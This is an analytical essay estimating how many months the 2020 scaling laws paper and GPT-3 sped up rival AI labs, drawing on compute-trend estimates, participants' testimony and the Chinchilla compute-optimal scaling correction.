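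People who built GPT-3 and worry about AI would naturally prefer to believe that it made little difference. Some of their former colleagues have defended the work with another argument, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling was inevitable. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, recalls a common argument there about a "hardware overhang". If developers made slow progress while chips kept improving, somebody could later scale up very suddenly, with massively disruptive results. Building large models early would leave less room for such a jump and make progress more gradual. Christiano thinks in hindsight that this effect was real, and that its benefit probably outweighed the extra safety work people could have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

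Ellen objects that using more chips also creates demand for more chips. Microsoft built data centers for OpenAI and Nvidia increased production, so the spare capacity was not simply used up. Ellen adds that anyone who wants to race could give the same justification.

Whoever is right about chips, the overhang argument holds only if OpenAI sped up the development of large models. If Google would have built the same model a few months later, OpenAI did very little to reduce the overhang. A defender therefore has trouble claiming both that the acceleration was small and that it was useful.

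Turc's view falls between the two camps. Scaling could be inevitable in her sense and still have come three months or three years later without OpenAI, so proving that it was inevitable would not show how much OpenAI accelerated it.

### What an outsider saw in 2020

Some of the best evidence on what people believed comes from comments that the writer Gwern posted in 2020, around the time OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users. When another reader asked why Google and DeepMind, despite their talent and money, hadn't already trained such a model in private, Gwern answered that they did not believe in scaling the way Sutskever and Amodei did.

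Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea it couldn't soon put into a product. DeepMind, in his view, expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, by working out the modules of the human brain, and believed its talent and private code protected it from competitors. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it had to bet on what he called "the God of Straight Lines On Graphs". He wrote that rivals could easily afford to copy OpenAI, but that they lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not try to overtake it until it was too late.

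He told the reader that neither DeepMind nor Google had a model like GPT-3 yet, which was right as far as anyone has since disclosed. His forecast for DeepMind proved wrong within months, when it privately trained Gopher with almost twice the compute of GPT-3. His forecast for Google was more accurate. Google kept building larger language models, but many of them used only part of the network for each token, an approach he considered a distraction. It announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022, nearly two years after the GPT-3 paper.

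Gwern revised his view after PaLM appeared. He wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had both "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", the former fairly quickly and the latter perhaps more slowly. By then he thought their problem was releasing products, more than a lack of belief in scaling. He still regarded Meta's researchers as unconvinced.

Others in the 2020 discussion doubted that disbelief was the whole explanation. One participant couldn't see what Google would use GPT-3 for, and wondered how many people there could approve spending $15 million. Another replied that better summaries of web pages and advertisements could be worth billions to a search company. If the first participant was right, a Google manager could have accepted every curve in the January paper and still declined to spend the money.

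Gwern's comments also show how little the paper had changed by then. About half a year after it became public, he still described the truth of the scaling hypothesis as a secret that OpenAI knew and its competitors did not. He followed the subject unusually closely, and though he may have underestimated DeepMind, he evidently did not think that publication had spread belief in the hypothesis.

One reader worried that the comment was dangerous because it amounted to an argument for competing with OpenAI. Another answered that any technology executive could ask why a competitor had an ability his company lacked. A third pointed out that car makers had known for years that electric cars were the future and had still been slow to switch.

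### The paper and GPT-3 in people's memories

Few speakers separate the scaling laws from GPT-3, the model that made them famous. The Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* lists both among the work for which Anthropic's team is known. This is natural for people who worked on both, but it makes their memories hard to use as evidence of the paper's own effect. The speakers' judgments about timing mostly concern GPT-3 or something broader.

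| Speaker | Judgment | What would have to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Irving | DeepMind got an extra push | GPT-3 |
| Unnamed researcher | Other laboratories moved about a year early | GPT-3 |
| Turc | Somebody would have reached the same scale, at an unknown date | GPT-3 |
| Ellen | A product like ChatGPT came at least a few years early | OpenAI |

People who remember GPT-3 changing minds in the summer of 2020 may be remembering examples posted on Twitter rather than the GPT-3 paper, let alone the earlier scaling laws paper. Shevlane found that Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak for about six weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out. They rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of the API posted examples of the model writing working computer code.

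Unlike most, Ellen discusses the January paper separately. He doesn't think it revealed anything dangerous in itself, but he calls its publication reckless because it led competitors to notice scaling sooner. He names no competitor that changed its plans after reading the paper and does not estimate how much time was lost.

The clearest testimony that the scaling laws affected a plan to raise money is about the people who wrote the paper. As Amodei and his colleagues prepared to leave OpenAI in 2020, they concluded from the curves that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive and that they had only a short time to start a competitor. "We're on a clock", one of them told Hao. In his conversation with Amodei, Midha recalls that Amodei and Tom Brown told him around then that they could get by with "like $500". Midha assumed they meant $500,000, and Amodei corrected him to $500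 million.

Anthropic's founders had made the scaling measurements themselves, so they would have reached the same conclusion even if OpenAI had never published them. Without the measurements, they might still have left OpenAI over their disagreements with Altman, but they would have had less reason to hurry and more trouble explaining why a new company needed so much money.

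## Estimates in months from training-compute trends

The most detailed published estimate covers the effect of GPT-3 rather than of the scaling laws paper. In a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by about six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He used the trend in training compute to work out when people would have expected a training run of GPT-3's size, then adjusted the answer by judgment. No later study seems to have redone the calculation.

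### How Cottier reached 11 months

Cottier used an interactive chart from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks inputs to AI development. He removed GPT-3 and everything after it, then extended the trend lines by eye with a straightedge until they reached GPT-3's training compute, 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a line reached that level a year after GPT-3's publication in May 2020, GPT-3 had come a year early by that measure.

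The answer depends on which models are on the line and when the line starts, so he tried five versions.

| Models on the line | Growth per year | Line reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models since about 2010 | 6.3-fold | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models since about 2016 | 12.6-fold | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models since about 2016 | 2.5-fold | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |
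| All models since about 2010 | not given | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Only the very largest models | 2-fold | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |

October 2026 is 77 months after May 2020, not 75, but the error hardly changes the weighted average, which is 0.4 × 17 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.2 × 33 + 0.1 × 22, or about 25 months.

Cottier thought 25 months was probably too long. Most of these trend lines run through typical models, but he wanted to know when the most expensive model would reach GPT-3's size. He noticed that language models often used about ten times as much compute as the trend predicted. When Google released Meena, for example, the trend was at about 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of what Meena had used. So he asked when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and got late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper. He also used the unnamed researcher's guess that GPT-3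 had pushed other laboratories ahead by about a year.

Cottier gave the average of the five lines a weight of 0.3, the upper-range estimate 0.5 and the researcher's guess 0.2. The result is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 11 months, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17. By this estimate, people should have expected a model like GPT-3 in April 2021. He thinks it came sooner mainly because OpenAI was willing to pay for the compute.

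### From 11 months to six

The 11-month lead over the trend does not measure the effect on other developers. Cottier used it as his starting point for estimating the effect on Google and DeepMind, then lowered it to six months without using a formula. He lowered it because Iulia Turc, the former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 did not surprise leading researchers, and because the trend lines covered many years and so didn't fully reflect how interested large developers had become in language models since 2018. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about the two companies' plans.

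Cottier then reused the six-month figure for a different quantity, the wait until another developer matched GPT-3 or found the scaling laws on its own, which is what Rethink Priorities reports. The two quantities can differ a lot.

DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020. If GPT-3 sped this up by six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished in June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. Without GPT-3, a wait of only six months for a comparable model would have required another group to finish one by November 2020. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have had one by then, even with GPT-3 as an example. By Cottier's own numbers, the wait would therefore probably have been roughly a year, which is still within his interval. Six months is more plausible for the scaling laws, because measuring them takes far less compute and other groups had already published parts of them.

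### Changing the inputs

Cottier could easily have made several of his choices differently, and the table shows how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 would be under the alternatives.

| Change | Months ahead of expectations |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Leave out the 75-month line | 9 |
| Keep only the two language-model lines | 8 |
| Weight the five lines equally | 13 |
| Weight the three final estimates equally | 13 |
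| Leave out the average of the five lines altogether | 5 |
| Allow for models three times above the trend instead of ten | 15 |

The estimate depends more on how far above the trend an expensive model could plausibly be than on whether the strangest input, the 75-month line, is included. At 6.3-fold growth a year, compute takes 15 months to grow tenfold, so the upper-range estimate is the 17-month line moved 15 months earlier. A factor of three would have moved it only about seven and a half months. A Google translation system from 2016 used roughly 350 times as much compute as the trend, but Cottier excluded it as too extreme. If he had treated such jumps as normal, GPT-3 would have seemed to come later than expected.

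Two of the three estimates therefore use the 17-month line, which gives it 62 percent of the total weight. If Cottier had placed his straightedge so that the line fell six months later, the final answer would have risen by almost four months.

The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Excluding the 75-month line, the remaining four have a standard deviation of 10 months, and Cottier used 10 months either way as a 90 percent interval. For a normal distribution, that range covers about 68 percent, and a 90 percent interval would need to be 16 months either way. He also combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, though he acknowledged that they overlap. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the corrected interval would run from 5 months behind expectations to 27 months ahead.

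Another check on the figure starts from the largest language models before GPT-3 and applies the growth rates of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, compute in the decade up to June 2020 grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for models that were among the ten largest when they came out. At those rates, models would have reached GPT-3's training compute 7 to 16 months after GPT-3 if growth started from Google's T5-11B, a general language model from October 2019, but only 2 to 7 months after if it started from Meena, from January 2020.

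The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether Meena counts. Meena is the right starting point for estimating when a company would use that much compute on language. If the question is when a company would use it on a general model that can do many tasks, T5-11B is the better starting point, and Cottier's 11 months looks reasonable.

### When rivals trained comparable models

The table gives the compute of the main models before and after GPT-3, mostly from Epoch AI's current data.

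| Model | Developer | Made public | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 9.1 × 10^21 |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
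| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10^23 |

Turing-NLG had more parameters than any earlier language model, but Microsoft trained it with half as much compute as T5-11B. The steady growth in parameter counts before GPT-3 therefore makes other developers look closer to GPT-3 than they were.

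These dates also allow a rough test of the January paper's effect by itself, because rivals had four months to read it before GPT-3 came out. Cottier thinks a developer with models of GPT-2's size could just about have matched GPT-3 in that time, with two months to prepare, one to train and one to evaluate the model and publish. Meta took longer with OPT-175B, even though it had better chips and software in 2022. It needed 78 days to produce the trained model and about four more months to publish. At that pace, a group that started on the day the scaling laws paper came out would have had a model in April 2020 and published it in August.

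The January scaling laws paper doesn't seem to have led anyone to start a giant training run right away, though it might have persuaded somebody to start preparing for one. No such run is known, and Gopher, the first model from a rival comparable to GPT-3, came out of a project that began before the GPT-3 paper.

A rival could have built such a model but not disclosed it after OpenAI published first. Cottier put the chance of this below 50 percent because he thought a group that OpenAI had beaten to publication would have improved its model and published within six months, and none did. But DeepMind held Gopher back for a year, so the lack of a rival publication within six months is only weak evidence that no rival had such a model.

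DeepMind and Google were both ahead of the trend when they caught up with GPT-3. If a run of GPT-3's size should have been expected in April 2021, then at 6.3-fold growth a year, one of Gopher's size should have been expected around September 2021. DeepMind finished Gopher about nine months before that. PaLM used eight times as much compute as GPT-3, which puts its expected date around June 2022. Google published PaLM two months before that date, and finished training it about seven months before that date if Cottier is right that this took 18 months from the GPT-3 paper. Google had also trained LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model, by September 2021, though Cottier thinks it was probably worse than GPT-3.

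These leads are consistent with a speed-up of around six months, but they don't independently support it, because the expected dates come from Cottier's own trend estimate. A company can also be ahead of the trend without any help from GPT-3, as Google was with Meena.

HyperCLOVA is harder to compare with GPT-3 because Cottier found figures for its compute that differed by a factor of ten. He was only 50 percent confident that it was at least as powerful as GPT-3. Naver had introduced its new supercomputers in October 2020, so it could have begun training HyperCLOVA then, five months after the GPT-3 paper.

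### OpenAI's own trend from 2018

GPT-3 came about two years later than another well-known trend would predict. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a chart in OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", shows a 300,000-fold rise in training compute between a 2012 image classifier and DeepMind's 2017 Go program. OpenAI first published the growth rate as a doubling every 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and later corrected it to 3.4 months, or nearly 12-fold a year. Compute would have grown only 12-fold over the whole period if it had doubled every 18 months, the pace of Moore's law.

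Amodei co-authored the analysis, which is presumably the forecasting project behind Anthropic's recollection of tenfold growth each year. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Zero at more than 10^23 FLOP. If the trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, developers would have reached GPT-3's compute by the spring of 2018. By May 2020, the largest training run would have used about 560 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, roughly the amount used for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023.

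OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate for the years it covered. A later fit to the same years with more models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. But growth didn't continue at that rate. Epoch AI found that compute grew about 4.4-fold a year from 2010 to 2022, doubling about every five and a half months. The Go programs had made OpenAI's trend look steep because they were unusually large and came at the end of its chart.

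The AlphaGo models may have used less compute than earlier estimates suggested. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a 150th of the older figure. On the current numbers, compute grew about 1,400-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the two systems compared in OpenAI's chart. Cottier's trend line for the very largest models probably included the old AlphaGo figures near its start, which would have made growth look slower, so refitting the line might change his 22-month figure.

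Whatever the flaws of this training-compute trend, people at OpenAI knew about it before they had the scaling laws. Anyone there who believed it would have considered a run of GPT-3's size modest. This is another reason to think OpenAI would have built a very large model even without Kaplan's experiments.

Between about 2018 and 2021, some other people used the same chart to calculate that a single training run would cost around a trillion dollars by 2025 if the trend continued. They concluded that the trend had to stop, and expected AI progress to stall unless somebody built artificial general intelligence first.

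### Did growth change after January 2020?

If the scaling laws paper had set off a lasting rush of spending, the compute used for the largest models should have started growing faster soon afterwards. It seems to have done the opposite. Epoch AI looked for changes in the growth rate up to May 2024:

- For language models that were among the ten largest of their kind when they came out, growth slowed around June 2020 to about 5-fold a year. A line with a bend fitted better than a straight one in 98 percent of resampled datasets.
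- For the ten largest models of any kind, growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year.
- For all notable models, the average was 4.1-fold a year and no bend was clearly better than a straight line.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth in training compute for leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold.

Growth slowed in 2020 because language models had caught up with the largest game-playing and image models. Language models had started out much smaller, so developers could enlarge them quickly with computers they already had. From about the time of GPT-3, further growth required larger clusters. GPT-3 was also ahead of the trend, which makes growth look slow in the period after it, when models returned to the trend. Compute rose only eightfold in the 22 months from GPT-3 to PaLM, or about threefold a year, then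 eightfold again in the 11 months from PaLM to GPT-4.

Some evidence suggests an acceleration. The 3.2-fold rate for notable models before June 2020 is lower than the 4.7-fold rate that Epoch AI now finds for 2010 to 2025, so growth must have been faster in the later years, unless the choice of which models to include has changed. But when Epoch AI allowed for an acceleration in its earlier data, the interval for the date of the acceleration ran from November 2013 to October 2023.

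Trend data make it look unlikely that the paper caused a large, permanent change in the growth rate of training compute. They are much less useful for detecting a six-month head start, which would shift the trend line to the left without making it steeper. At 5-fold growth a year, a six-month head start amounts to 2.2 times as much compute on any given date. That would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models, since Turing-NLG and GPT-3 came out less than four months apart and differed in training compute by a factor of 19.

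The dates are also too imprecise to separate the possible causes. The 90 percent interval for the bend in the language-model trend runs from April 2019 to December 2021, which includes Microsoft's first investment, the scaling laws paper, GPT-3 and the release of its API. And a chart can't show how fast compute would have grown without the paper. Growth might have slowed even more without it if developers needed new reasons to keep multiplying their budgets.

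Spending was rising before 2020. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. The higher figure may mean that spending has accelerated, or only that the two estimates cover different models and years.

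The clearest surge was in chip sales and came three years after the paper, which is consistent with the record of spending decisions. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity the industry added each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by Nvidia's new H100 chip. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Does a six-month lead last?

Speeding up Google and DeepMind by six months would not by itself have brought later AI milestones forward by six months, because OpenAI was ahead of them. If Google had trained PaLM half a year later, OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT in November 2022. The delay would have affected OpenAI only indirectly, through weaker competition and later access to the other two companies' research. The effect on milestones could be larger if the scaling measurements also brought GPT-3 forward, because then OpenAI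 would have been slower without them too.

Some people worried about AI risk think an early speedup in AI progress grows over time. In their view, an impressive product attracts investors, engineers and orders for chips, which help produce a better product sooner, and eventually AI speeds up AI research. Releasing a product six months early would therefore bring advanced AI forward by at least six months. In a 2023 debate about Anthropic, one critic guessed that the company's existence had already shortened the time to advanced AI by three to five months, mostly by hurrying the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that this effect would probably compound.

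An opponent in that debate doubted that releasing a product earlier would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. The leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the months between ChatGPT and GPT-4. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and attracted much of the same investment. Other products, such as image generators, were attracting money too. An early release also gets policymakers' attention sooner, which could slow AI development later.

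The opponent was also right to doubt that compounding adds months. Suppose progress depends only on what developers have already achieved, so that each model funds the next. Moving the first model six months earlier then moves every later one six months earlier too. The gap in dollars and chips grows as spending and chip use grow, but the gap in time stays at six months. It would widen only if progress also depended on the date, for example if investors were more generous in 2021 than they would have been in 2022.

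The lead could easily shrink, though, because not everything depends on when the product is released. If investors respond to a sufficiently capable model, a later ChatGPT would have used a better model and attracted money faster. If construction is the slow part, the lead lasts longer. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and a company that starts six months late will probably finish about six months late. The opponent in the 2023 debate guessed that the truth was somewhere between these two cases, which seems sensible.

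According to the hardware overhang argument, chips would have kept improving anyway, so developers who started later could have caught up faster. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 but only $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, mainly because Nvidia's newer chips did more work per dollar. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023.

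A rough calculation assumes that without the scaling work every budget would have come six months later, that training compute grows 5-fold a year, and that chips would still have improved on the same schedule. If chips improved 49 percent a year, they would have made up about a month and a half of the delay. At the faster rate implied by Cottier's two costs, they would have made up about three and a half months. That leaves a lasting lead of roughly two and a half to four and a half months.

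The third assumption is the weakest. If Remmelt Ellen is right that demand from AI companies drives chip production, a later boom would have delayed new chips, and more of the six-month difference would have lasted. Demand from AI companies probably had less effect on chip production in 2020 than in 2023, since the chips Meta used for OPT-175B reached the market around the time of the GPT-3 paper and cannot have been a response to it.

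Developers can also catch up by increasing their spending faster. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that something similar happened between 2010 and 2018, when developers could scale up rapidly because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the compute available. This lasted until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. If a delayed start had let developers grow the training compute of language models 10-fold a year instead of 5-fold, they would have closed a six-month gap in about 14 months.

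GPT-3's compute was well past 10^22 FLOP, so most companies could no longer have caught up that way. Google and DeepMind may have been exceptions. Google had trained Meena, and DeepMind had used about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Both could have moved large clusters to language models within months of deciding it was worth doing.

The head start from the scaling work should matter more for early milestones than for distant ones, because catching up takes time. If the work brought GPT-3 forward by six months, it could well have brought ChatGPT forward by most of that. A model that can do a researcher's job depends on many more years of chips, data centers and research, which leaves more time to make up for a slower start.

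## The 2022 Chinchilla correction and the cost of the 2020 error

The head start may have been worth less than six months, because the 2020 paper's rule for dividing compute put too much into model size and too little into data. The paper's curves were a reason to pay for more compute, but a laboratory that also followed the rule would have trained a very large model sooner and ended up with a weaker one than the same compute could have produced. DeepMind published a better rule in March 2022, along with Chinchilla, a model it had trained to test the rule.

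### What DeepMind found

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of a compute budget in three ways:

- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each, and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
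- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of model sizes within each. On a chart of loss against size, each budget makes a valley, with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a formula to the final losses from both experiments, L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β. This is the same kind of sum that the MIT-led group had used in 2019, with one term for model size, one for data and a floor, E.

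The best number of parameters for a given amount of compute C grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 in the three analyses, compared with C^0.73 in the 2020 paper. So parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, which means about 20 tokens per parameter at the scale of these models.

The gap between the two rules widens as compute budgets grow. With a hundred times the compute, the 2020 rule gives about 29 times the parameters (100^0.73) and about 3.5 times the data (100^0.27). Under the DeepMind rule, both grow tenfold. The two plans use the same compute, because 29 × 3.5 and 10 × 10 are both about 100.

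DeepMind tested the rule against Gopher, its largest language model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Skilled forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on all but four of 62 tasks in the BIG-bench collection.

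Not all of this gain came from the new split. DeepMind also changed the optimizer, which improved results, and adjusted the mix of training text. Training on four times as much text also made it more likely that the training data included some of the test material, though Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests where they thought this was less of a concern. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But in a smaller comparison, at 10^21 FLOP, a model sized by their rule clearly outperformed one sized by the 2020 rule, and later work has supported increasing model size and training data at roughly equal rates.

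### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers usually raise it during a short warmup, then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this decline over about 130 billion tokens for every model, and used the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A run that stops while the rate is still high ends with a worse loss than one planned to stop there. Hoffmann and colleagues thought this had biased the results toward larger models. They also pointed out that many of OpenAI's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had over 500 million.

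Two groups investigated the disagreement in 2024, and both found that the learning-rate decline explained little of it. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced most of the gap to OpenAI's parameter count, which left out embedding parameters. These are a small part of a large model but most of a tiny one. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with a million other parameters has nearly 5 million embedding parameters, and a model with a billion others has about 47 million. The second model is 1,000 times larger than the first by OpenAI's count but only about 180 times larger in total. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it really did.

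To check this, they used the DeepMind formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes in the 2020 study, and counted the parameters as OpenAI had. The exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), with over 900 training runs at about OpenAI's original scale. They started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up and changed one thing at a time. The exponents in the table come from their main dataset.

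| Set-up | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiment | C^0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the last layer | C^0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | C^0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decline to each run | C^0.57 |
| Drop the decline and tune the optimizer for each model size | C^0.50 |

The last layer turns a model's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute of larger models by about 10 percent and that of the smallest by about 90 percent. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for small models was about as long as the entire most efficient run, or longer. Small models needed extra data to get past the warmup, which made them seem to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with model size. The reproduction starts well above the published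 exponent of 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 directly, then lowered it to correct for training small models on overly large batches of text.

Both studies found that the counting mattered most, and Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.50 without any decline in the learning rate. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the older explanation, that the 2020 error came from extrapolating from the early part of training runs. That explanation is hard to reconcile with either study.

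These were ordinary mistakes, and another group measuring the law in 2020 with similar compute could easily have made some of them. They mattered because the experiments were small, and their effect shrinks as models get larger. But finding them would have taken little compute. Porian and colleagues' final experiment and the search for its settings together used about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, a little over a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, though Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for.

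### A correction to the correction

DeepMind's third method was also flawed, which matters because people have used its formula to estimate the cost of the 2020 error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the DeepMind results from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart, and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Their stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

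The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues' version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658,

which implies about 20, in line with the first two methods. The main conclusion of the Chinchilla paper therefore survives, but the estimated waste gets smaller.

### How much compute the error wasted

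Cottier made his estimate in 2022 with the original Chinchilla formula, which predicts a loss of 2.0025 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. He found that the least compute needed to reach the same loss was about 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, using a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens. OpenAI had used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about three times as much.

This factor can be converted into time using the growth rate of compute. If the compute used for language models grows 6.3-fold a year, or 0.8 orders of magnitude, as in Cottier's trend, a factor f is worth 12 × log10(f) / 0.8 months. A factor of 3 is worth about 7 months, so a developer with a better split could have reached GPT-3's loss with the compute that was typical 7 months earlier.

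With the corrected formula, GPT-3's loss is about 2.009. Of this, 0.059 comes from having too few parameters and 0.132 from having too few tokens, so the shortage of data raised the loss more than twice as much as the shortage of parameters. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters, trains on 780 billion tokens, and needs 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate of wasted compute falls to a factor of 1.6, or about 3 months.

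The corrected estimate changes who could have matched GPT-3 with the better rule. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained a 20-billion-parameter model with about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP in early 2022. That was nearly enough compute for a model as good as GPT-3 by Cottier's estimate, but half of what the group would have needed by the corrected one.

Two later papers estimated the gain from the Chinchilla rule as part of measuring how much of AI's progress has come from better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 for models on the scale of PaLM. They took the lowest loss that the 2020 formulas predict for each compute budget, then calculated how much compute a model needs to reach it under the DeepMind formula. The comparison is somewhat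 shaky because the 2020 and DeepMind formulas were based on different text, split into tokens in different ways, and a laboratory that followed the 2020 rule might not have reached the loss that the 2020 paper predicted.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues avoided that problem in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by scoring both splits with the DeepMind formula. They found a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they give for a typical notable model in 2023. But they used the original rounded constants, and with the corrected ones the calculation gives about 2.3. They also assumed that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, though they warned that the recipe used for many models is unknown.

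| Estimate | What it compares with the best split | Factor | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier | GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 3 | 7 |
| The same, corrected formula | GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 1.6 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Losses predicted by the 2020 formulas | 1.25 to 1.6 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The 2020 rule in full, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| The same, corrected formula | The 2020 rule in full, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.3 | 5.5 |
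| Corrected formula | The 2020 rule in full, at GPT-3's compute | 5 | 11 |

OpenAI did not fully follow its own rule for GPT-3. If it had, as the last row assumes, GPT-3 would have had about 510 billion parameters and only 100 billion training tokens, and OpenAI would have used five times the necessary compute. All the estimates in months would be about 15 percent higher at the slower, 5-fold growth that Epoch AI finds after 2020.

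### Which models followed the rule

The best-known large models after GPT-3 did not follow the 2020 rule closely either. The table compares each model's size with the size the rule would have given for the same compute. The last column divides the compute each developer used by the minimum needed to reach the same loss, according to the corrected formula. That formula comes from DeepMind's models and text, so the ratios for other developers' models are approximate.

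| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Parameters under the 2020 rule | Compute used / compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 510 billion | 1.6 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 520 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 720 billion | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 1.1 trillion | 3.0 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 |
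| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 810 billion | 1.0 |

Ho and colleagues describe GPT-3 and PaLM, which were trained on 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, as close to the 2020 recommendation. But at GPT-3's compute, that recommendation works out to about 0.2 tokens per parameter.

The token counts suggest a simpler explanation, that developers copied GPT-3. Three of the next models were trained on 270 billion to 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute to train Megatron-Turing NLG. Under the 2020 rule, they would have used about 30 percent more data than GPT-3, but they used 10 percent less and tripled the parameters. The waste may also be greater than the table shows, because the formula fits poorly for models with very few tokens per parameter. In the DeepMind data, several models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had far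 higher losses than others trained with similar compute.

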